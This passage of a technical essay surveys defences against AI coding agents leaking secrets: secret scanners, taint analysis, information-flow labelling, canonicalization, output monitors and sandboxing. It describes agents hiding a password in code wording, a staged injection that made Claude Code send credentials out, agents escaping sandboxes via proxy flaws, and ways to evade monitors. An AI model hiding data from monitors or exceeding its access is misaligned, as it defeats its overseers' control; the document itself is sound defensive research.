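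The same method can catch the crash reporter. If the company listed its settings as a source and the function that uploads crash reports as a sink, the tool could report a path between them even though the commit contains no password. Someone would still have to decide whether the program is supposed to send those settings, because a legitimate error reporter also sends data to an outside service.

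### The lattice behind the labels

The theory comes from the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who published a general model of information flow in 1976. In the model, every piece of data belongs to a security class, and a policy defines which classes may flow into which. *A* → *B* means data of class *A* may flow into a place of class *B*. When a program combines data of classes *A* and *B*, the result has the class *A* ⊕ *B*, the lowest class into which both may flow.

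Suppose the booking company wants to protect passwords and customer records separately. It needs four classes: public, password, customer, and combined, for data derived from both kinds of secret. Public data may flow anywhere, while combined data may flow only to places in the combined class. These classes form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two classes have a single lowest class above them and a single highest class below them. A tool can therefore determine the class of any combined result. It also needs to check only one step at a time, because a series of permitted steps can never produce a forbidden flow.

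In the logging example, the message combines public text with the password, so its class is password. The log is public, and the policy does not allow data to flow from password to public. Ordinary taint analysis uses the simplest form of the model, with two classes, tainted and untainted. A sanitizer is an exception to the policy that lets data move from a secret class to a public one, so a faulty sanitizer can let a password through without an alert.

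Dorothy and Peter Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977) turned the model into a check simple enough to include in most compilers of the time. The check can prove that a program's supposedly non-confidential results do not depend on confidential input. This property is close to noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined five years later. The Dennings named Lampson's confinement problem as an important application of their check.

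Such a proof has to cover two kinds of flow. In an *explicit* flow, the program copies the secret or calculates something from it, as in the four lines above. In an *implicit* flow, the program uses the secret to decide what to do:

```
if password == "":
    log.write("No password set")
```

These lines never copy the password into the log, but the presence or absence of the message tells a reader of the log whether the password is empty. The Dennings' method compares the security class of the condition with the class of everything the program might change as a result. Here the condition depends on a secret and the log is public, so the code fails the check, even though the message is useful and reveals very little.

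Most practical taint tools ignore implicit flows because nearly every program makes decisions based on its settings, and flagging every such decision would produce so many alerts that developers would soon stop reading them. A program that passes an ordinary taint check may therefore still have implicit flows. Stricter certification catches these flows, but it covers only the data that a program stores and passes on, so it misses covert channels such as timing.

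### When the leak happens before the program runs

Now suppose the agent reads the password from the settings file, types it into a test, and commits the test. The password is then an ordinary fixed string in the code. The program never reads the settings file to get it, so there is no source to trace it from.

Better taint analysis would not solve this, because the forbidden flow happened while the agent was running, and the program it wrote may contain no such flow. The same is true if the agent hides the password in its choice of names or the order of functions in the code. A perfect analysis of the date fix would correctly conclude that the fix leaks nothing when it runs.

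In the notation used earlier for noninterference, the question is whether the commit *C*(*p*, *s*) depends on the password *s*. The agent computes the commit, so a company that wants to trace how the password flows into it has to track what the agent has read. A company that examines only the finished code can only look for signs that the password affected it.

### Searching for strings that look like secrets

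Secret scanning looks for strings that resemble passwords, keys or tokens. The documentation of *detect-secrets*, an open-source scanner, describes three methods. The first matches patterns for known formats. Many online services issue tokens with a fixed beginning and length, which makes them easy to recognise, and the scanner can sometimes check with the service whether a token works. The second looks for suggestive variable names, such as "password", next to a hard-coded value. The third uses Shannon entropy to find strings that seem random.

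For a string of *n* characters in which the character *c* appears *n*<sub>*c*</sub> times, the entropy per character is

*H* = −Σ (*n*<sub>*c*</sub>/*n*) log₂(*n*<sub>*c*</sub>/*n*),

where the sum runs over all the different characters in the string. This is the formula used earlier to calculate a commit's capacity, with the frequencies of characters in place of the probabilities of versions. A string that repeats one character scores 0. A string that uses *k* characters equally often scores log₂ *k*.

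Hexadecimal text uses only 16 characters, the digits and the letters a to f, so it can score at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits per character. A random key of 40 hexadecimal characters scores slightly less, about 3.7 on average, because some characters happen to appear more often than others in such a short string. Git traditionally identifies each commit by a public, harmless checksum, also 40 hexadecimal characters long. Its characters are just as evenly spread, so it also scores about 3.7.

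By default, *detect-secrets* flags hexadecimal strings with an entropy above 3.0, so it catches both the key and the checksum. Raising the limit to 3.9 would let through nearly all such keys along with the checksums. No limit can separate them, because entropy measures only how evenly the characters are distributed, which is the same for both. A lockfile can contain hundreds of checksums, so many scanners skip such files or require a suspicious word near the string.

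Short passwords cause the opposite problem. The company's 12-character password can score at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, even though every character was chosen at random. One repeated character lowers the score to 3.4. *Rare Not Random*, a post by the maintainer of the scanner Betterleaks, gives 3.5 as the cutoff that the popular scanner Gitleaks uses for secrets without a known format. About half of all random 12-character passwords contain a repeated character and would fall below that cutoff. The earlier figure of 79 bits for such a password is much higher because it reflects how many passwords could have been chosen, while the scanner's score depends only on how often each character appears in one string.

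The post tested entropy on thousands of labelled strings from real repositories. The 3.5 cutoff found 70.4% of the secrets, but only 21.1% of the strings it flagged were real secrets. The post proposes instead measuring how unusual a string is with a language model's tokenizer, which keeps common words whole and splits unfamiliar strings into many pieces. "Hello World" (11 characters) becomes two pieces, or 5.5 characters per piece, while a sample 24-character token becomes 22 pieces, or 1.1 characters per piece. Flagging strings below 2.5 characters per piece found 98.6% of the secrets, and 57.3% of the flagged strings were real secrets.

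That is a large improvement for a small change, but the maintainer has a stake in the result and suspects that some of the labels are wrong. The new measure also does badly on weak passwords such as "password123", which look like ordinary language. The booking company can search for the exact string of its own database password, so it doesn't have to guess which strings are secrets.

### How accurate are secret scanners?

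A scanner's *precision* is the share of its alerts that are real secrets, and its *recall* is the share of real secrets that it finds. Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, ran nine scanners on 818 public repositories containing 15,084 known secrets, and none did well on both measures. GitHub's scanner had the best precision, at 75%, but it found at least one occurrence of only 36% of the distinct secrets. Gitleaks had the best recall, at 88%, but fewer than half of its alerts were real.

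Of the 60 different passwords in the collection, Gitleaks found 51 and GitHub's scanner found 14. GitHub's scanner has high precision because it focuses on known token formats, but most passwords have no format to recognise. Basak and colleagues also found many Git commit IDs among the false alarms, as expected from the entropy calculation. Some scanners missed secrets because they skipped whole file types or had no rule for a particular service.

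These figures are more than three years old, and the scanners have changed since. The collection also favours pattern matching, because its candidate secrets were found with 761 patterns and then checked by hand. It omits any secret that fits none of those patterns, so the true recall is probably lower.

Language models can reduce the false alarms. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, 2025) uses patterns to pick out candidates and a small language model, trained for the task, to judge each one in context. It scored 0.985 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The model is given only the candidates that the patterns select, so it can dismiss a checksum but cannot recover a secret that the patterns missed.

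Static scanners can still raise many false alarms. In a test on real credentials from web applications, *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) counted 1,402 false alarms from a single scanner, including identifiers that build tools generate. Another scanner, Titus, reached a precision of 78.4% but found only 20.6% of the credentials.

*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested three scanners on 292,527 lines of code from four open-source projects. They produced between 0.034 and 0.233 findings per 1,000 lines. At those rates, a 20,000-line program would produce about one to five alerts, which a developer can easily check. Mishra's own scanner produced the fewest findings, and all ten were false alarms. Scanners also miss data in forms they are not built to recognize, which is how the disguised secrets in the Ghostcommit demonstration got past them.

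### What do malicious package detectors look for?

Other tools examine whole packages for harmful behaviour. Guo and colleagues compared 11 of them, in 16 variants, on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages from npm. Most of the tools are static, though some also run the package. One variant only ranks packages by how suspicious they look, so the main comparison covers the other 15.

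The table shows seven of them. The false alarm rates follow from the study's precision and recall figures.

| Detector | Main evidence | Malicious packages found | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| OSSGadget | Suspicious words and patterns | 91.6% | 79.3% |
| IntelGuard | Language model with expert reports | 93.8% | 1.5% |
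| GuardDog | Data flows, installation scripts and links | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| SAP, decision tree | Statistics learned from known malware | 65.6% | 0.1% |
| GENIE | Strict rules about data flows | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | Language model without reports | 44.4% | 0.7% |

Static analysis struggles mainly because malicious and harmless packages use the same functions. A build tool and a credential stealer may both read files, run commands and connect to a server. Packj treats the ability to do these things as suspicious, so it catches almost all the malware but also flags most of the harmless packages. OSSGadget searches for words that also appear in comments and instructions. GENIE raises fewer false alarms because it requires several kinds of system information to flow into the same web request, but it therefore misses simpler thefts.

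GuardDog uses taint analysis to look for data flowing from sensitive sources to the network, and ignores installation scripts with known legitimate patterns. Guo and colleagues credit taint analysis for GuardDog's good results. But two of the tool's 22 rules account for more than 90% of its detections, and those two look for suspicious installation scripts and links. Taint analysis may therefore have contributed less than the overall score suggests.

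The tools were best at detecting packages that both collected data and sent it out. On average, they detected 85.4% of these, compared with 72.2% of packages that only sent data and 40.0% of those that only collected it. Many programs read the computer's name or contact a server, but sending that name to an unknown server is harder to explain. Credential theft was harder to recognise because legitimate login libraries use the same functions. The crash reporter would be hard to recognise for a similar reason, since error reporting normally involves collecting and sending data.

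Tools that learn from old malware can also lose accuracy as attackers change their methods. SAP's decision tree detected 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. Attackers had switched to shorter, plainer code that looked more like ordinary code, rather than becoming better at hiding. Guo and colleagues found no attempt at evasion in 80.3% of the whole collection. GuardDog's accuracy recovered after its developers updated its rules.

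The comparison may favour some tools. The experts who checked the malicious packages used GuardDog and OSSGadget to find the places worth examining, and the study's first author, Wenbo Guo, helped create IntelGuard. The researchers had to rebuild SocketAI from a published description, so the security company Socket's commercial service may perform better. They also chose popular harmless packages, which probably made the test harder for every tool because large packages tend to cause more false alarms.

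The study measured how well these tools find harmful code. A package that behaves properly but has a stolen password hidden in its comments would count as harmless in the study, and none of the tools looks for such passwords.

Other checks take less effort because they examine only a package's records, not its code. Schmid and colleagues built a tool that looks for nine warning signs, such as a missing link to the source, an invalid signature or a lack of provenance. They caution that a package with none of these signs may still be unsafe, because the tool doesn't examine its contents. The results can help a company decide which dependencies to examine more closely.

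### How much can a language model add?

IntelGuard and SocketAI used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, yet IntelGuard found 49 percentage points more of the malware. SocketAI prompts the model to judge the code and then challenge its own conclusions, which often led the model to withdraw a correct alert. IntelGuard picks out the parts of a package that use sensitive functions. It then searches a collection drawn from security experts' reports for similar malicious code, and gives the model those examples with the experts' explanations of why they were harmful.

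Guo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, tested IntelGuard on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless packages from PyPI, the Python registry. It classified 99% of them correctly, missing 1.5% of the malware and flagging 0.5% of the harmless packages. When the researchers used a program to scramble the names and structure of the code, accuracy fell only to 96.5%, but the false alarm rate rose to about 4.3%.

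Language models without the expert reports did far worse on the scrambled code. GPT-4o mini judged 52.82% of the packages correctly, little better than a coin toss, and missed most of the malware. The larger GPT-4o flagged 62% of the harmless packages as malicious. IntelGuard uses a different model from these two, so the reports may not explain the whole difference. All three models are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones would probably do better with or without the reports.

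The researchers scanned PyPI between July and September 2025 and flagged 54 packages that nobody had reported as malicious. PyPI's security team confirmed and removed 24 of them. On the larger npm collection described above, IntelGuard's recall was 93.8%, compared with 97.7% in its creators' original npm test. A company should expect recall of 93.8% or lower on its own code.

A language model can help most where a decision depends on context. For instance, it could flag a date fix that adds an error reporter for no reason, strange wording, or unnecessary files. But if an agent has hidden an encrypted password in choices that all look normal, the model may have nothing unusual to detect.

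### Does it help to watch the code run?

A company can also run the code and record what it does. This is called dynamic analysis in a test and monitoring in everyday use. It can reveal what static analysis misses, such as code that a program downloads only after it starts. But it shows only what the program does during that run, so a test can miss malware like event-stream's.

Tan and colleagues staged seven supply-chain attacks. Their automatic method recovered only 48% of the expected steps when it used all the available monitoring data, not much more than with the best single source. A manual search found traces of 37 of the 47 attack phases. Much of the evidence was therefore in the logs, but the automatic rules either didn't recognise it or couldn't connect it to the rest of the attack.

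Some phases of the attacks were much easier to observe than others. The researchers found traces every time an attacker first got in, ran code or sent data out. They found traces of only four of the nine data collection phases, and no trace of the one credential theft. The malware often did this work in memory, without creating files or starting new programs.

An agent that leaks a password through a commit leaves less to observe at the end of the leak. But the company has an advantage over the defenders in these tests when the agent first reads the password, because the harness runs each of the agent's commands and can record that the agent opened the settings file. Opening the file doesn't prove a leak, but it identifies the commits that deserve more attention.

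### Why most alerts would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if leaks are rare. Suppose a large company's agents write 1,000,000 commits a year, and 100 of those commits leak a secret. A detector that finds 95% of the leaks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless commits would catch 95 leaks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. These figures are invented, but the detector would be better than most in the npm comparison.

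| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad commits | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless commits | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are real, or about one in 106. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

P(bad | alert) = (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0094.

If a person needs five minutes to check each alert, the company will spend about 840 hours to find 95 leaks and will miss five others. The reviewers may miss more, since people tend to become less careful after dismissing a hundred false alarms.

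Reducing false alarms would help much more than finding every bad commit, which would add only five real alerts. Lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, and roughly half of all alerts would be real.

This is why precision in a laboratory test can be misleading. Nearly half of the packages in the npm comparison were malicious, and 97% of GuardDog's alerts were correct. With the same detection and false alarm rates, fewer than 0.4% of its alerts would be correct if only one package in 10,000 were malicious. Monitoring has the same difficulty, since only 51 of the 188,270 log records from one attack staged by Tan and colleagues showed signs of it.

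One remedy is to require two detectors to agree. If the company added another detector with the same accuracy, and the two made mistakes independently, both would flag the same 90 or so bad commits and about 100 of the same harmless ones. But real detectors often make the same mistakes. Based on their separate false alarm rates, GuardDog and IntelGuard should have had fewer than three false alarms in common by chance in the npm comparison, but the published figures imply that they had about 29. Two secret scanners that both rely on entropy would be an even worse combination, because the same checksum would trigger a false alarm in both.

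The company can also narrow the search to commits written by agents that had opened a file containing a secret. Suppose there are 20,000 of these commits and they contain all 100 leaks. The original detector then raises 294 alerts, of which 95 are real. The detector is no more accurate, but a person can now check its alerts in about three working days.

### Why no detector can be perfect

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a perfect general detector for leaks that happen when a program runs. According to the theorem, if some programs have a certain behavior and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has that behavior.

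No detector can determine, for every program, whether it will ever write a password to a public log. Suppose one could. Take any program *Q* that has no access to the password or the log, and build a larger program that runs *Q* and then writes the password to the log. The larger program leaks the password exactly when *Q* finishes, so the detector could determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

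The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but far too many to check, so the practical difficulty remains.

The theorem only rules out a detector that always gives an answer and is never wrong, so useful detectors are still possible. The Dennings' certification provides a guarantee about the flows it covers, but it raises some false alarms. For example, it would reject a program that multiplies the password's length by zero and logs the result, although that result is always zero. Other tools can handle ordinary code, but only by allowing both missed leaks and false alarms. A tool may also return no answer when a program is too complicated to analyse, and the company can then refuse the change until somebody simplifies it. This is reasonable for a date fix, which should not need complicated code.

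Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to a password hidden in the wording of the date fix. The theorem is about what a program does, and two versions of the fix can do exactly the same thing while carrying different messages. The password is hard to detect because every line of the commit may be one that an honest agent could have written. The warden faced the same problem with the prisoners' letters.

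## Which defences work without recognising the leak?

Even if the booking company can never tell which commits hide a password, it can prevent the leak by not giving the agent the password. If the agent has to read a secret, the company can restrict where the agent's later output goes, or rewrite that output so that less hidden data survives.

### Keeping the real secret out of the sandbox

The simplest option is for the company to give the agent placeholders, in the form of a settings file with the usual entries but invented values and a test database of invented bookings. The date fix works just as well with these, and the password to the test database is useless to a stranger.

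Swapping one file isn't enough on a developer's laptop, because GitGuardian's figures suggest that a working secret has about eight copies there. A fresh machine is safer. According to Anthropic's documentation, each Claude Code cloud session gets a new virtual machine with a fresh copy of the repository. Files that exist only on the developer's laptop, such as those Git ignores, never reach that machine.

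When a task needs a real outside service, the agent can use a key without seeing it, because a trusted program between the sandbox and the service adds the key to each request. In Claude Code's cloud version, such keys are called network secrets. A proxy adds them after the request has left the virtual machine, so they never appear in the machine's files or settings. GitHub access is similar, except that the machine holds a limited credential, which a proxy exchanges for the real one.

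This arrangement has risks. Each network secret lets sessions reach its service, even if the network settings would otherwise block that address, and any command the agent runs can still read ordinary environment variables. A database usually has its own login method rather than accepting web requests, so the booking company would probably need a different go-between for its database.

The agent can also leak any data the hidden key unlocks. If it can query the real customer table, it can copy customers' names into a test without knowing the key. The go-between should therefore have narrow permissions, such as read-only access to a few invented rows.

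Credentials can also be short-lived. InfoQ recommends limiting them to one task and one repository. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic leaves the user's credentials in the computer's own password store and gives the virtual machine a restricted token for each session, which it can cancel separately. If the company cancels a token before releasing the agent's commit, the token is useless to anyone who extracts it. A short lifetime helps less against code that uses the token immediately, and the TanStack attackers needed only six minutes.

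An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why the company prefers such limits to relying on the model's judgement. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but also told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on files and network access would have stopped the credentials from being sent.

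### Running the task with a false secret

Placeholders have a theoretical basis in secure multi-execution, which Dominique Devriese and Frank Piessens introduced in 2010. *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow* (2021) describes the simplest version, which runs a program twice. The first run gets only the public input, with dummy values in place of secrets, and produces the public output. The second run gets the real secrets, and its output goes only to people allowed to see them.

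Suppose the agent receives the public material *p* and an invented password *d* instead of the real password *s*. In the notation used earlier, the company then publishes the commit *C*(*p*, *d*). Since *s* does not appear in this expression, changing it cannot change the commit. This satisfies noninterference without anyone inspecting the code. If the agent's output is random, the probability of each commit is P(*C* = *c* | *p*, *d*), which doesn't depend on *s* either. The guarantee holds even if the agent is hijacked and uses an encoding that nobody knows.

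The guarantee fails if information from the secret run gets back to the public one. Suppose the company tests each version of the fix against the real database and tells the agent whether that version passed. Each answer can reveal up to one bit of information about the real password, so 20 answers can reveal up to 20 bits. The company should run that test after the agent has finished, and a person should decide what to do about a failure.

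Secure multi-execution also leaves a program's output unchanged if its public output never depended on the secret. A language model may write a different fix each time it runs, but the company needs only one that works.

*Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) explains that the original method is inefficient because it runs the program once for each security level. The booking company's four security classes would need four runs. With *n* independent kinds of secret, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, or 1,024 for ten kinds. The paper also proves that this inefficiency is unavoidable for any method that guarantees noninterference, preserves well-behaved programs and treats the program as a black box.

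The booking company can avoid most of this cost by skipping the secret runs, because it wants only a public commit. It then does a single run with a false password, which costs no more than usual.

An agent given a dummy secret loses the ability to fix problems that depend on the real value. In the earlier example, an unusual character in the password crashed the connection code. With a dummy password, the agent might never see that crash, so somebody would have to tell it which kind of character causes the problem, deliberately revealing a little about the password. If the secret is the private source code that the agent has to edit, no dummy can replace it.

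### Labelling what the agent has read

When the agent must read real secrets, information-flow control can restrict what it does afterwards. The method applies Denning's security classes to a running agent. *SPA* (2026) explains how one such system, FIDES, keeps a two-part label for everything in the agent's context, recording how confidential the information is and how trustworthy its sources are. FIDES checks each tool call against this label and blocks calls that would break the rules.

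Commands are harder to control than simple tools, because nobody can reliably predict what a command will read or change. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, describe a system, built mostly at Microsoft, that watches each command as it runs. It records every file the command opens and every site it contacts, and combines their labels:

label of command = label of agent's context ⊕ labels of files opened ⊕ labels of sites contacted.

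The symbol ⊕ combines labels as in Denning's model. For confidentiality, each label lists the people who may read the data, and combining two labels keeps only the people on both lists. If the developer and the accountant may read one file, and the developer and the manager may read another, only the developer may read anything derived from both.

Flowsh holds a command's file changes in a temporary layer and applies them only if the rules allow it or the user approves. It checks network requests before sending them, because they can't be undone. Even a request to read a web page can send data out, because its address can contain data. Kim and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but still wrote to a public wiki.

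The labels stay with the files. If the booking company's agent reads the settings file and then edits the date code, Flowsh marks the edited code as confidential, whether or not it contains the password. The agent can't avoid this label by hiding the password in the code's wording, because Flowsh assigns the label based only on what the agent has read.

The rules that Kim and colleagues tested, however, let confidential data go anywhere as long as the agent has read only trusted material. An agent that has read only the settings file can contact GitHub without approval, but it needs approval if it has also read a stranger's bug report. The rules therefore stop hijackers but don't prevent leaks caused by accidents or the agent's own shortcuts. Users can remove this exception. Kim and colleagues expect that doing so would mean more approvals and fewer completed tasks, but they did not measure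 the effect.

### How well does labelling work?

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with three ordinary sandboxes and a simpler labelling system that treats every command's output as untrusted and confidential. The agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, attempted 17 office and programming tasks and the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench benchmark, each three times. The researchers also built 19 attacks and assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes once it has read the planted text. The table shows the results when nobody was available to approve anything.

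| Defence | Office and programming tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sandbox | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Simple labelling | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

Of the three defences that stopped every attack, Flowsh let agents complete the most tasks. Agents completed even more under the standard sandbox, which was modelled on Claude Code's settings. The three attacks it failed to stop were all repetitions of one that altered a settings file. A company might reasonably block that file and keep the standard sandbox, although a different attack could exploit another gap.

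Flowsh was tested with a simulated user who could approve blocked actions and never made a mistake. It completed 88.2% of the office and programming tasks and 67.8% of Terminal-Bench, asking for about 1.2 and 0.4 approvals per completed task respectively. The open sandbox needed 6.7 and 9.7 if it asked about every action it could not guarantee to be safe. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked whether Flowsh's warnings help real people decide correctly.

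Tasks that combined secrets with untrusted material were the hardest. Without approvals, Flowsh completed 6 of 27 such runs, compared with 21 of 27 when the approver was available. An agent that reads strangers' bug reports and has access to a password file faces the same combination. Flowsh also made tasks take 17% to 34% longer.

Flowsh identifies a destination by its host, so it can't distinguish a private GitHub repository from a public one. It also checks only what happens inside its sandbox, so if the developer uploads the finished commit from an ordinary terminal, nothing checks its label.

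Labels also tend to spread, which researchers call label creep. Once an agent has read one secret, everything it writes is labelled confidential, and so is the work of any agent that reads that output. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in groups of agents connected in different ways. They measured the share of tool calls that involved a sensitive label, as a stand-in for work the rules might block.

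Groups with more direct connections did better because fewer agents had to pass on sensitive data for others. Adding agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents was effective too. The booking company could do this by using one agent for database problems and another for date fixes.

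No arrangement prevented the loss completely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need a safe way to remove labels. Removing them safely is difficult when one context mixes text from many sources. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each input. The estimate would have to be very accurate to protect a 79-bit password.

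### Rewriting code into a standard form

Canonicalization puts the company in the position of the active warden, who alters every letter without knowing which ones contain a message. If a tool that knows nothing about the password *S* turns the agent's commit *C* into a standard form *f*(*C*), then

*I*(*S*; *f*(*C*)) ≤ *I*(*S*; *C*).

The data processing inequality implies that rewriting can remove information about the password but never add any. If the tool can produce only *M* different results, at most log₂ *M* bits of that information remain.

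Suppose the date fix involves twenty two-way choices, ten about layout, four about the order of items and six about names and design. Standardising the layout and order reduces the possible versions from about a million to 64, so the commit can carry six bits instead of 20. The 79-bit password would then need at least 14 commits rather than four.

A formatter removes most of the choice in how code is laid out. It reads the code into a tree of the program's structure, discards most of the original spacing and prints the tree in one style. Black, a formatter for Python, compares the program's structure before and after formatting to check that the meaning has not changed. Many formatters deliberately keep some of the author's blank lines and line breaks, so a little choice remains.

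Sorting works for lists whose order doesn't matter, such as the fields in many settings files. It needs more care elsewhere. For example, sorting Python imports may break a program, because loading one module can change how the next one behaves. The company can also allow only basic English letters and symbols in all but a few named files, as curl does.

If a tool can generate a file, the company should discard the agent's copy and generate its own. For example, a lockfile is determined by the list of approved packages and the state of the registry, so a trusted machine can produce it without input from the agent. npm's clean installation command then stops if the lockfile doesn't match the package list. The agent can still choose which packages to request, but a short approved list limits that choice.

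All this has to happen before the pull request opens. Many projects run their formatter in CI, by which time anyone can read the agent's original version on a public page. To prevent a leak, the company has to run the formatter in the trusted program that takes the commit out of the sandbox.

Names, comments and design are harder to standardise because people need them. A tool could rename every local variable to a number, but the code would be hard to maintain. Another language model could rewrite the fix instead. In tests by Choi and colleagues, this kind of rewriting destroyed nearly every watermark, but it might also introduce a bug that the company's tests don't cover.

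A more thorough approach is to have a second agent, which has never seen the password, write the fix from the first agent's description of the problem. The first agent can still leak the password through that description, since a line of 100 keyboard characters can carry up to about 657 bits, far more than the password needs. If the first agent may only choose from a list of 16 kinds of bug, the limit falls to four bits, but the second agent has to redo most of the work.

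### A monitor for everything the agent sends

Metere's monitor, published in May 2026, applies the same idea to all the messages an agent sends. Its text stages fall into three groups by function.

The stages that standardise messages remove invisible characters, replace look-alike letters and put fields into a fixed order. Stricter stages make spacing and punctuation uniform and replace certain words with a standard synonym. An optional stage has a language model rephrase the whole message.

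Other stages look for known credentials and estimate how much hidden data a message could contain, erring on the high side. For example, they count a block of *n* characters in a common encoding with a 64-character alphabet as up to 6*n* bits.

The remaining stages limit how much hidden data can leave and when messages are sent. Each destination has a budget of hidden bits that refills at a fixed rate, and the monitor delays or blocks suspicious messages once the budget is used up. It can also release messages at regular intervals so that their timing carries no information, though this slows the agent's answers. Only rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel open.

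Metere doesn't say how large the budget should be. If it starts at *B* bits and refills at *r* bits per hour, a sender can use at most *B* + *rt* bits in *t* hours. With a budget of 20 bits and a refill of one bit per hour, a sender could leak the 79-bit password in 59 hours, so the company would have to replace it before then. A message that hides data in ordinary wording may also use little of the budget if no stage recognises how much data the wording can carry.

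In the default setting, the monitor removed all the hidden data from five kinds of text channel. It flagged the messages in four others but removed none of their hidden data, because its stricter stages only raised alerts. With every stage enforcing its rules, no hidden data got through any of the tested text channels. Metere reports an average reduction of 60.2% over eleven channels in the default setting, but the paper lists results for only nine, which average 55.6%.

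Metere built the monitor, sells it through a company called Enclawed and also wrote the hidden-data programs used to test it. The synonym stage follows a fixed set of rules, and an attacker could choose words that the rules don't cover. The rephrasing stage might remove those words, but the measured test did not include that stage. If the stage's language model is unavailable, messages pass through without rephrasing.

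Rewriting messages is also much safer than rewriting code. Spaces at the start of a line can determine what a Python program does. Replacing a look-alike letter could damage a test for Greek or Russian names, and replacing a function's name with a synonym breaks the program. Metere lists long blocks of code among the legitimate content that aggressive settings might disturb. This approach suits the booking company's commit messages, pull request descriptions and perhaps comments, while a formatter handles the code.

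### Tying an artifact to its source

Once the company has accepted a commit, it also needs to know that the program it ships comes from that commit and nothing else. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often differ because they include the time, the name of a folder or files in whatever order the computer listed them. Developers fix this by recording the exact version of each tool, using a set date and sorting the files. Independent machines can then build the program and compare checksums.

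This also closes a covert channel. Hydan could hide data in a compiled program because many versions of the program behave identically. If a company accepts only the version that an independent machine also produces, *N* is 1 and the capacity is log₂ 1, or zero, so a compromised build machine can no longer hide data in its choice of instructions.

The comparison doesn't detect malicious code that comes from source or tools both machines use. Rebuilding XZ Utils from its release archive would have reproduced the backdoor, because the archive contained the extra build script. A compiler that secretly adds malicious code could also add it on every machine. David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a test for such a compiler. The test builds the suspect compiler's source with a different compiler, uses the result to build the source again,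 and compares the output with the suspect compiler's binary.

Provenance, a signed record from the build service, requires less work than a reproducible build. The record contains the artifact's checksum, so a customer can confirm that the file is the one the service built and that it came from the expected repository. The customer still has to trust the build service, whereas a reproducible build lets outsiders check the service's work. SLSA's strictest build level also uses secret isolation, because it requires the service to keep its signing key away from the project's own build commands.

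Neither method examines the source, so if the agent hid the database password in the date fix, both checks would only confirm that the package matches the leaking commit.

### Running unreviewed code without secrets

The company can restrict a CI machine much as it restricts the agent. One job builds and tests the unreviewed change with no secrets, no permission to alter the repository and no outbound connections, so any malicious code that runs there has nothing worth stealing. A separate job holds the publishing token and runs only after a person approves the change.

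The testing and publishing jobs have to be completely separate. They must not share a cache, because the TanStack attackers reached the publishing job through a shared one. The publishing job should also rebuild the program rather than use files from the testing job. An approval should apply to one exact commit, so that it doesn't cover code added after the review.

Human approval helps only if it comes before any of the code runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code ran or processed a project's files before the user agreed to trust them. In the most direct case, a developer who downloaded a repository to review a pull request could run an attacker's command just by starting Claude Code there. Anthropic now delays this step until the user has agreed to trust the folder.

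Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and Anthropic found that they looked less carefully as the requests piled up. Many pull requests in the Ghostcommit survey also reached the main branch without substantive review. Anthropic cut permission requests by 84% by letting commands run freely inside a sandbox with no network access by default. This leaves users more time for the requests that matter, such as a change to a build script.

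The crash reporter would get past all of these CI controls, so the company needs to restrict the running program too. It could send crash reports through a trusted program that accepts only a few fixed fields, such as the error's type and line number, just as Lampson proposed a strict format for bills.

### An allowed service is part of the boundary

Most sandboxes with network limits still let the agent reach a few services, and those services may be able to reach others. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) analyses how OpenAI's agents got to the internet through flaws in the package proxy they installed software from. GitLab argues that if a program can take over a destination on its allowlist, it can reach everything that destination can. The same applies to CI machines, which often use such a proxy.

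GitLab recommends blocking proxy functions that an installer never needs, such as administrative ones. The proxy should be able to contact only the registries it serves. Its owners should watch for unusual traffic, including long connections, large outbound transfers and repeated requests for packages that don't exist. They should also protect any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were on the public internet.

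These measures would make a takeover harder, but they wouldn't prevent every leak. For example, OpenAI's agents built their later message board using the ordinary permission to install packages.

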